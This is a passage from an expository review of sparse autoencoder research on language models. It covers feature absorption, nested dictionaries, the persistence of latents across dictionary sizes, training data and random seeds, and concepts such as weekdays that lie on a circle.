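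In Gemma 2 2B, one latent in an SAE with about 16,000 latents looked like a good detector of words starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. To test whether that latent also carried the first letter, researchers prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and switched off latents one by one. The latent for "short" had by far the largest effect on the answer. They then removed from its direction only the part that aligned with a separately trained detector for initial S, and repeated the test. Switching off the latent now made little difference. The model was using the information that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had encoded it in the latent for "short" instead of the latent for initial S.

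Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma 2 and some on small Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only clear cases, so it probably understates the problem. Some splitting is harmless. One SAE had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l, and someone who wanted all the L-words could use both. Absorption is worse because the exceptions are arbitrary and can't be seen in the texts on which the latent fires. A researcher who relied on a "deception" latent could miss cases that other latents had absorbed.

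### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues looked for a way to tell whether a larger dictionary adds information or only rearranges it. Their method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information the smaller SAE was missing, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

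*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* applied the method to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so the paper grouped the larger SAE's latents by how similar their directions were to those in the smaller SAE. Adding a latent to the smaller SAE usually lowered the reconstruction error if its similarity to the closest match there was below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma 2), and usually raised the error if it was above.

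Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 fell below the threshold for similarity to latents in the 768-latent SAE. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, error rose by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close match, so the difference in size accounts for most of the unmatched latents.

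The remaining latents, called reconstruction latents, had to replace existing latents rather than just be added. Each was grouped with its close matches in the smaller SAE, and the new latents in the group replaced the old ones. This almost always reduced the number of latents active per token. Adding the novel latents and swapping in the rest could turn an SAE of 768 latents step by step into one of 12,288.

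The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Templeton and colleagues also found this with much larger SAEs, of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Leask and colleagues cite their finding that a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. (About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.) These omissions are compatible with a single true inventory, since a list that is too short will leave things out. Composites are harder to reconcile with one, because they would mean that the longer list contains the wrong entries.

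### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller dictionary, as the blue-square latent would. To see whether these reconstruction latents were composites, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary instead of on the network's activations. The second SAE had to rebuild each direction from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents".

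Many of these decompositions are easy to interpret. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The latent for Android has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

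The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest ordinary one, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. So the entries of a large dictionary are at least partly combinations of entries that a small dictionary would contain. They conclude that no single size gives a canonical list, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

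The decomposition is only partial, since the meta-SAE accounted for just 55% of the variance in the directions it was rebuilding. The rest may be noise, or it may be specific to each latent. Manfred Eigen, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was a well-known German scientist whose name starts with E, just as Einstein was. A network that stores different facts about the two men must represent them differently, and those general properties don't distinguish them. Some part of the "Einstein" direction may therefore be just as basic as "Germany".

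### Nested dictionaries

If absorption comes from the training objective, a different objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their main SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents in a fixed order. It reconstructed each activation five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and all 65,536. The training loss added up the five reconstruction errors.

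The example of "short" shows why this helps. Suppose the first level contains only latent 1, the general latent, and the second level contains both latents. If latent 1 does not fire on "short", the first level outputs zero, and its squared error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. If latent 1 fires, the first level outputs p, and the error is ‖c‖² = 1. Training now penalizes latent 1 each time it fails to fire on the word.

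Bussmann and colleagues compared their nested SAEs with standard ones that also had 40 latents active per token on average. On the first-letter test, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE, and needed one latent per letter instead of three. In a model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In a standard SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had one for "Lily".

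This is good evidence that the holes come from the SAE, not the network. The nested SAEs explained slightly less of the variance (70%, against 72%), so a researcher who judged dictionaries only by reconstruction error would have chosen the one with more absorption. But the improvement comes from a new assumption, that a good inventory should also work when we cut it short, and from five sizes the researchers picked. The assumption was correct in their artificial data, where the true features formed a tree, and the nested SAE recovered that tree. Nobody knows whether the assumption holds for Gemma.

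### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues agree that dictionaries change with size, but they deny that this counts against a single underlying list. Their uniqueness theorem doesn't cover SAEs, which are approximate and probably far too small. Their recovery principle is that, if atomic features exist, such an SAE will contain the most common ones, and larger SAEs will keep those and add rarer ones.

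To state it precisely, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active, and rank the features from the most common to the rarest. T(m) is the sum of these shares for every feature ranked below the m-th. Theorem 2 guarantees that a dictionary of m latents recovers feature i, both its direction and the inputs on which it fires, whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or on the total number of features. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guaranteed list can only get longer.

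The theorem requires the dictionary to use the same number of active latents per input as the atomic dictionary does, and its reconstruction error to be within a constant factor of the best possible. Any two features must also sometimes occur apart, and their strengths must vary freely. A separate theorem covers families in which one general feature accompanies either of two specific ones. It guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs, but not that their directions are right, because these families don't fix the directions, as with the dogs and labradors.

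The guarantee is also weak. If the shares fall off as 1/i², the tenth feature is a hundredth as common as the first. T(m) is then about 1/m, and the guarantee covers the i-th feature only if i² is at most m/C. Even with C as low as 1, a dictionary of 4,096 latents is guaranteed to contain only 64 atomic features. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover far more in simulations. A high recovery rate in a real network would still go well beyond what the theorem guarantees.

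Peng and colleagues tested the principle on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually so that a search system can find texts with similar meanings. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, doubling the number each time, on data from 90 million texts. All the SAEs discussed earlier describe activations for single tokens inside models that generate text. Peng and colleagues leave such SAEs for future work, and their results may not carry over to them.

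### Parents that disappear and return

The principle implies that if feature splitting breaks up a general latent as the dictionary grows, that latent should eventually come back. Peng and colleagues explain why with an example. Let p, c and d be perpendicular directions for "pet", "cat" and "dog", so that a cat gives the activation p + c and a dog gives p + d.

- With one latent, the best direction is a mixture, 2p + c + d, scaled to length 1. It fires for both animals, so it looks like "pet".
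- With two latents, the best directions are p + c and p + d, also scaled. Each rebuilds its animal exactly, and no latent fires for both.
- With three latents, the dictionary can hold p, c and d. A "pet" latent exists again, but now two latents have to fire for each animal.

They call the mixtures molecules. In this account, as the dictionary grows, its entries match the network's features less closely for a while and then match them again.

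The three-latent case works only if the SAE allows two latents to fire at once. It also fails under a penalty on total strength, which favours the composites however large the dictionary is. The recovery principle avoids this problem by fixing the number of active latents and leaving their strengths free. Even then, the composites and the separate directions both rebuild these two activations perfectly, so their errors are the same. The errors differ when the ratio of "pet" to "cat" changes, because a composite fixes that ratio. Chanin and colleagues saw a related effect in their artificial data. When the general feature varied a little in strength, its latent fired weakly alongside the specific one, as a correction.

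Peng and colleagues found a real case in words that start with "a". In the Gemini dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups: "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" still fired on every "ah" word, but on only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words. Those three groups now had their own latents. At 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" again fired on at least 93% of each group, and all four groups also had their own latents.

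They then checked three larger hierarchies: the first letter and first two letters of 200,000 common English words, the continents and countries of about 69,000 cities, and the classification of about 123,000 species from kingdom to genus. For each category, they found the single latent that best identified its members. Average accuracy was highest in the two largest dictionaries at every level, general as well as specific.

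However, the number of active latents also changed with dictionary size. SAEs with up to 4,096 latents used 32 per text, the next three sizes used 64, and the two largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents as well, the dip for "a" disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. That gives some support to the idea of a stable inventory, but it also means the return of the "a" latent isn't clear evidence for the effect of size.

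A looser limit on active latents might not solve the problem in language models. Chanin and colleagues found less absorption in Gemma SAEs with more active latents, which agrees with Peng and colleagues. But changing the size or sparsity never removed absorption completely, and SAEs with many active latents also had first-letter latents that fired on too many wrong words. Researchers also can't set the correct number of active latents, because nobody knows it.

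Leask and colleagues broke down an "Einstein" latent from a large GPT-2 dictionary into entries typical of a small one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, breaking down a latent from a small dictionary into entries from a large one. The latent, from the Gemini dictionary of 4,096, fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They rebuilt its direction from 17 entries in the dictionary of 131,072, and several of the 17 cover just one of these meanings. Since latents can be broken down either way, being able to write one direction as a sum of others doesn't establish which of them are basic to the network.

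Experiments on the network itself could help decide which inventory is correct. Chanin and colleagues, for example, switched off the latent for "short" and observed the model's spelling. Peng and colleagues show which latents recur and which categories those latents track, but they ran no similar experiment, so they don't show whether either embedding model uses them.

### Different training texts

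An inventory also depends on which texts the activations come from. If an SAE keeps the most common features in its training data, two SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both. A feature that is rare in one dataset may be missing from the SAE trained on it. For example, a refusal latent appeared only when researchers trained an SAE on chat transcripts.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of 16,384 latents on five collections: the full corpus, the parts built from Wikipedia, the parts not built from it, and two halves made by splitting the datasets at random. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match, depending on the model and the pair of collections. The range was still 25% to 57% after the researchers excluded every match with a rival candidate. This exclusion would remove, for example, a blue-square latent that matched both "blue" and "square".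 Latents that were common in both collections were much more likely to match, as the principle predicts.

The baseline for comparison was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched across collections, and the median was 1%. SAEs are clearly more stable, but PCA is a weak baseline because a small change in the data can rotate its components a long way when the data vary almost equally in several directions. Some of the pairs of collections also overlapped, since the full corpus contains all the others. Even in the best case, about two fifths of the directions in one SAE dictionary had no counterpart in the other.

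### How much of a dictionary lasts

The most direct test of the principle is whether latents in a small dictionary reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues call a latent persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary, where matches must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and no two latents can share a match. The table gives the share of latents that are persistent, first with the original number of active latents and then with 128 active latents in the smaller SAE.

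| Latents in the smaller SAE | Gemini, original | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, original | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 directions had a match in all five larger ones, which suggests that a bigger dictionary is not simply a new list. But using 128 active latents, which removed the dip for "a", lowered persistence in five of the six comparisons. Peng and colleagues say this supports raising the number of active latents together with the dictionary size.

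At 32,768 latents, fewer than half were persistent with either setting, even though they needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. Under the principle, the number of persistent latents should grow, but the percentage need not. The number did grow in the original Gemini SAEs, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881. Persistent latents also tended to be the common ones. That fits the principle, but it would also happen if SAEs learned common patterns more reliably because they had more examples of them.

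Some of these matches could be between a composite and one of its own parts, as with the blue square. Peng and colleagues also compared when latents fire, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, which is harder for such matches to reach. If the nine coloured shapes are equally common, the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is only 0.5. At 4,096 latents, 59.7% of Gemini's and 66.4% of Nemotron's passed, so composites can't explain most of the persistence.

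Simulations suggest what to expect if the theory were exactly right. Peng and colleagues built artificial data from 4,096 known features and trained SAEs on it with the correct number of active latents. Between 94% and 96% of latents were persistent by this measure, even with a threshold of 0.8. The lower share in real models could come from the wrong number of active latents, imperfect training, or activations that atomic features only partly describe.

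Some of the mismatch between dictionaries of different sizes doesn't come from the difference in size. Peng and colleagues trained second copies of some Gemini SAEs, changing only the random seed. At 4,096 latents, 87.0% of the directions matched between the two copies, but at 32,768 latents only 54.5% did. Most of the mismatch at the larger size therefore appears even between dictionaries of the same size.

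## How the inventory changes with the random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, which the random seed determines. A researcher may have reasons to prefer a large dictionary to a small one, but not one seed to another. If two SAEs are trained on the same network and data with the same settings but different seeds, any difference between their dictionaries comes from the SAEs' training and not from the network.

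Early comparisons found little difference between seeds. Almost all latents matched between Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also found similar directions in two ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 Small. But when they trained two SAEs to preserve the model's predictions without having to reconstruct its activations, the SAEs learned quite different dictionaries. This means that many sets of directions can lead to roughly the same output. When Braun and colleagues also required the activations in later layers to stay close to the originals, the two seeds again produced similar directions.

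The ordinary SAEs in these comparisons used ReLU and a penalty on total strength. Many newer SAEs are TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest strengths, and these depended much more on the seed.

### Matching two runs one to one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on activations from one feedforward block of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

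The latents were paired using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 in the first dictionary has similarity 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2 in the second, while A2 has similarity 0.85 with B1 and 0.2 with B2. B1 is the closest match for both A1 and A2, but it can be paired with only one of them. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.1. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm chooses that pairing.

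Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The similarities fell into two groups, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common. Most of the unshared latents were in the second group, whose latents Paulo and Belrose call orphans.

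SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. Llama is a much larger model than Pythia and its dictionary was four times the size, so either difference could explain the lower overlap. On Pythia, agreement fell when the dictionary had more latents or allowed more of them to fire at once, and it rose with longer training.

If each SAE found a different part of one fixed list, enough runs should find every entry at least twice. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This proportion fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

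Many orphans look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label the latents, then scored each label by how well it predicted where the latent would fire in new text. One orphan responds to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE has a similarity of only 0.10 and fires on short strings of characters inside longer words. Orphans scored lower on average than shared latents, but a researcher who trained only one SAE would still miss many latents from other seeds that have good labels. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features a model truly uses.

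### How often each latent reappears

A comparison of two runs gives only a yes or no for each latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs so that they could estimate a probability instead. These were TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Their estimate of the latent's reappearance probability is

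p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

where Xᵢ is the count for latent i and N is 95. A latent with a match in 76 of the other dictionaries has a probability of 0.8.

They call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95, which means a match in at least 91 of the 95, and unstable if its probability is at most 0.05, which means no more than four matches. Roughly half the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable. The average probability was about 0.75.

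Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues for making agreement between seeds a standard measure, reports the same pattern in Pythia-160M. Matched latents there had an average similarity of 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most common. This fits Peng and colleagues' principle that SAEs recover common features first. Unstable latents in GPT-2 often respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "wr", while stable ones more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones.

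To see how much the two groups matter to the model, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of latents from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Unstable latents fire less often, so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. At the average rates above, four unstable latents fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent. Deleting the unstable latents still did far less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

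The reproducible part of a dictionary therefore seems to account for most of its performance on ordinary text. But this test measures averages, so a latent that fires on one token in a million would hardly affect the result even if it completely determined the output on that token. Rare latents are also the least likely to recur across seeds. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use an inventory to find rare, dangerous behaviour.

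When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable proportion fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Reconstruction quality stabilizes with much less training data than the dictionary does. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens. The two reconstructed activations about equally well, but only 29% of their latents passed Paulo and Belrose's matching test.

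The figures of 35% from Paulo and Belrose and about 10% from Gerasimov and colleagues are not directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose required both encoders and decoders to match, and gave each latent its own partner. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same one. The rule about partners makes little difference, since both groups also tried the other rule and got almost the same matches. The encoder requirement may matter more, because two latents with the same direction can fire on different inputs. The two groups also took activations from different places, with Gerasimov and colleagues using the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. Model and dictionary size don't explain the gap, because in the experiment closest to Paulo and Belrose's, on Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues still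 found that only 8% to 11% of latents were unstable, depending on the layer.

Increasing the dictionary size didn't consistently reduce stability. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the proportion of unstable latents from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia.

### Different directions in the same subspace

When a latent from one SAE doesn't reappear in another trained with a different seed, the second SAE may have missed that part of the activation space or divided it differently. For example, the x and y axes share no direction with the same axes rotated by 45 degrees, but both pairs span the same plane.

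Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that SAEs trained with different seeds divide the same subspace into different latents. They looked at each SAE's unstable latents, which don't recur across seeds, and found the perpendicular directions that captured the most variation among them in one SAE. Those directions captured almost as much of the variation among another SAE's unstable latents.

But this subspace is large. The unstable latents have an effective rank of about 450 to 500 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Effective rank counts dimensions, weighting each by how much the latents use it. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction. A reproducible subspace is therefore much weaker evidence for a correct inventory than a reproducible list would be.

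Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how a subspace could recur across seeds when its latents don't. They built the data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, and each activation was the sum of eight of them. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane, which the paper calls a shared rank-2 subspace. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds all recovered the 80 features almost perfectly. For the 20 features in the plane, the reappearance probability was only about 0.25, and the latents matched the true directions poorly. Yet the plane itself was much more consistent across SAEs than chance would predict.

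The plane is difficult because it breaks the spark condition in the classical uniqueness theorems. If all 100 features are equally likely, an activation contains 1.6 features from the plane on average, so two or more often occur together. No three directions in a plane are linearly independent, so the condition fails when this happens.

The data still had a true set of features, and the activations contained information about them. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which only one unstable latent fired, subtracted the features that the SAE had recovered reliably, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's latents were. The method required knowing how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a real network.

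GPT-2's unstable latents may have a different cause. A concept that varies continuously, such as position on a circle, would also give many equally good sets of directions, even without a hidden list of 20.

### A network with random weights

The latents that are stable across seeds in a trained model depend on structure that the model acquired in training. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights to check whether the method would produce similar dictionaries from any activations. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, the proportion of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable.

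Automatic labelling would not have revealed the difference, because latents from the random network could also get labels that predicted well where those latents fired. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a latent can respond to a recognisable group of words without corresponding to anything the network has learned. Agreement between seeds is a stricter test of a latent than whether it has a plausible label.

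### Making the runs agree

Going back to ReLU SAEs is one way to get more agreement between seeds. The table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results for several designs on GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
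|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU SAEs are by far the most stable across seeds, but they leave about 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents. TopK SAEs with fewer active latents also agree more across seeds but reconstruct less accurately. Stricter sparsity may leave fewer nearly equivalent dictionaries for training to find from different seeds.

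Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M. Matched latents had an average similarity of 0.80 in their TopK SAEs and a lower average in their ReLU SAEs, even though the researchers chose each design's settings to maximise agreement. More of the ReLU latents than the TopK latents almost never fired, and these contributed little to agreement, which may explain part of the conflict.

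Another approach is to order the latents, as in Bussmann and colleagues' nested dictionaries. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* reports that this improves agreement because it rules out some rearrangements of the same content. Hierarchical TopK uses a related idea, and the table shows modestly worse reconstruction.

Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025. These keep each direction in the dictionary close to a weighted average of representative activations, usually the centres of clusters in the data. Fel and colleagues reported that this made dictionaries more stable. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that every run started with the same dictionary, made of the cluster centres, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began.

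Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts and found that they converged more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations, the average distance between runs (1 minus the cosine similarity) was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs, compared with 0.17 for TopK. Ordinary SAEs that started from the cluster centres agreed better across runs than the archetypal ones did. The constraint also reduced the variance explained on Pythia from 94% to 76%. The tests used only one layer of Pythia and, for vision, only pictures of rabbits.

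Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs end with the same result, from stabilization, where runs that started out different become more alike during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the result. This distinction also matters for SAEs that aren't archetypal. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in a public collection for Gemma 2 had started from the same seed, so some of the resemblance between its dictionaries for neighbouring layers may come from their shared initialization.

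Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. The method needs several full training runs to produce one dictionary. The brief training afterward also made some latents less reproducible than they had been in the pool, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. Since the method selects latents that recur, their recurrence is not independent evidence that they are correct.

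Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder with a search that finds the best strengths separately for each activation. This search improved agreement on both artificial data and Pythia, whereas Nelson and colleagues' better encoder had helped on artificial data but not on Pythia. Across two language models and two vision models, the average similarity between matched directions was 0.84, about 18% above the average for six SAE designs. This supports Nelson and colleagues' view that the problem on Pythia was mainly optimisation. But the gain over the strongest of the six designs was only 2%, and the search makes training require more computation.

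High agreement can also mislead if a dictionary contains many copies of the same direction. One version of Choi and colleagues' method scored 0.85 on a vision model, but 5,564 of its 12,288 directions were near-duplicates. Adding a penalty for similar directions removed all but one of the duplicates and lowered the score to 0.78.

### Whether disagreement means there is no correct list

Some researchers treat disagreement between seeds as a sign that several inventories are equally good. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports an average similarity of about 0.35 between dictionaries trained with different seeds and calls them "different but equally valid decompositions".

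Disagreement between seeds doesn't by itself show that the network lacks a single correct inventory. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data approach the same dictionary under certain conditions. The two most demanding are that training gets close to the lowest possible loss and that only one dictionary achieves that loss. The same reasoning applies to seeds. If seeds disagree even with plenty of data, one of these two conditions has probably failed, but both concern the SAE rather than the network. Training may have got stuck at a higher loss, or the researcher may have chosen a dictionary size for which many dictionaries are equally good.

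Song and colleagues deliberately produced the second problem by training SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 known features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but two SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Each SAE had found nearly all the features, and the disagreement came from the surplus latents. The 20 features in Gerasimov and colleagues' plane are a harder case because the SAEs failed to find them, but a correct list existed there too.

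These examples show that dictionaries can differ even when there is a single correct inventory. Like the toy models, they can't show that GPT-2 has one. The plateau at 8% is still a problem for anyone who regards the differences between dictionaries as measurement error, since a thousandfold increase in data did not remove them. A defender of a single inventory has to attribute the differences to the SAE's design and show that a better design converges.

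### Whether agreement means the list is correct

Agreement between seeds is useful evidence that an inventory is correct when the SAE's assumptions are true. Choi and colleagues compared seven methods on 16 kinds of artificial data. Methods whose runs agreed more also came closer to the true directions (correlation 0.90) and strengths (0.99). But all the data were sparse sums of fixed directions, as the methods assume, so the correlations don't show what agreement means for a network that doesn't fit this assumption.

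Two latents can also match across seeds without having the same effect on the model's output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent's contribution from the activations of a vision model, then separately removed the contribution of its match from another seed. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in output differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second SAE had random directions, so the matches carry information. But even among pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, between 11% and 41% failed. Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, and more data might improve the matches.

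Even if every latent recurred with the same effect, the method could be making the same error each time. In the coloured-shapes example, the composite "blue square" could have a reappearance probability of 1, because the loss favours it whatever the seed. Absorption is an error of this kind that occurs in practice. The control with a random network doesn't rule out such errors, because a trained network can have real structure that every SAE describes in the same wrong way.

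Changing the method is a better test of whether a concept is a basic unit than changing the seed. In Choi and colleagues' ReLU SAEs for a vision model, a latent for golden retrievers reappeared almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.99, in a separately trained dictionary four times as large. With their own method, the retriever latent in the smaller dictionary corresponded to six latents in the larger one, including ones for fur, tails and puppies. A researcher who had used only ReLU SAEs would have had good reason to think "golden retriever" was a basic unit.

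## Concepts that are continuous shapes, not single directions

The dictionaries compared so far are all lists of directions, but some concepts may not fit that format. Temperatures and colours vary continuously, and the days of the week repeat in a cycle. If a network places the values of such a concept along a curve, there may be no good answer to how many features the curve contains, and two SAEs could describe it equally well with different directions.

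### Days of the week on a circle

In the best-known example, from 2024, Engels and colleagues took SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped latents with similar directions, and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In one group, the seven days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and in another, the months did the same.

To distinguish a circle from a pair of unrelated features, which also needs two dimensions, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of the first, and dog breeds, each with its own direction, an example of the second. A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates aren't independent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both are usually non-zero at once. Real data rarely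 meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each group came. They concede that the resulting "degree" of reducibility may be subjective.

They also checked whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average value. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

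Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued that a list of features leaves out how the features are arranged relative to each other. For example, someone could keep all seven weekday latents, perfectly labeled, but change their directions to any seven that are nearly perpendicular. The inventory would stay the same even though the directions would no longer reflect the order of the days.

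### Six directions, rotated

Two different dictionaries can exactly rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 where every angle is equally common. Dictionary A has six directions, at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. Dictionary B has the same six directions rotated by 30 degrees. In both, each point lies on or between two neighbouring directions and is a weighted sum of them.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
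|---|---|---|
| Strengths for the point at 20 degrees | 0.74 (at 0°), 0.39 (at 60°) | 0.20 (at 330°), 0.88 (at 30°) |
| Average total strength | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Average squared error if only one latent may fire | 0.087 | 0.087 |

The two dictionaries share no direction, yet no measure of error or sparsity favours either. The usual matching test doesn't help, because its score depends on how finely the dictionaries divide the circle. Each of the six directions in B is 30 degrees from its nearest neighbours in A, a cosine similarity of 0.87, so all six would count as matches at a threshold of 0.7. If each dictionary had only three directions, 120 degrees apart, and B were rotated 60 degrees from A, the similarity would be 0.5 and none would match.

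The circle doesn't determine the number of directions either. With twelve directions and one latent firing, the error falls to 0.023, and adding more directions lowers it further. We could count one circle, two axes, six directions or twelve. The philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that the number of objects depends on what we count as an object.

This assumes that activations occupy the whole circle. If they occupied only seven places on it, a dictionary with one direction for each place would fit the activations better than any rotated copy.

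### Whether the weekdays fill the circle

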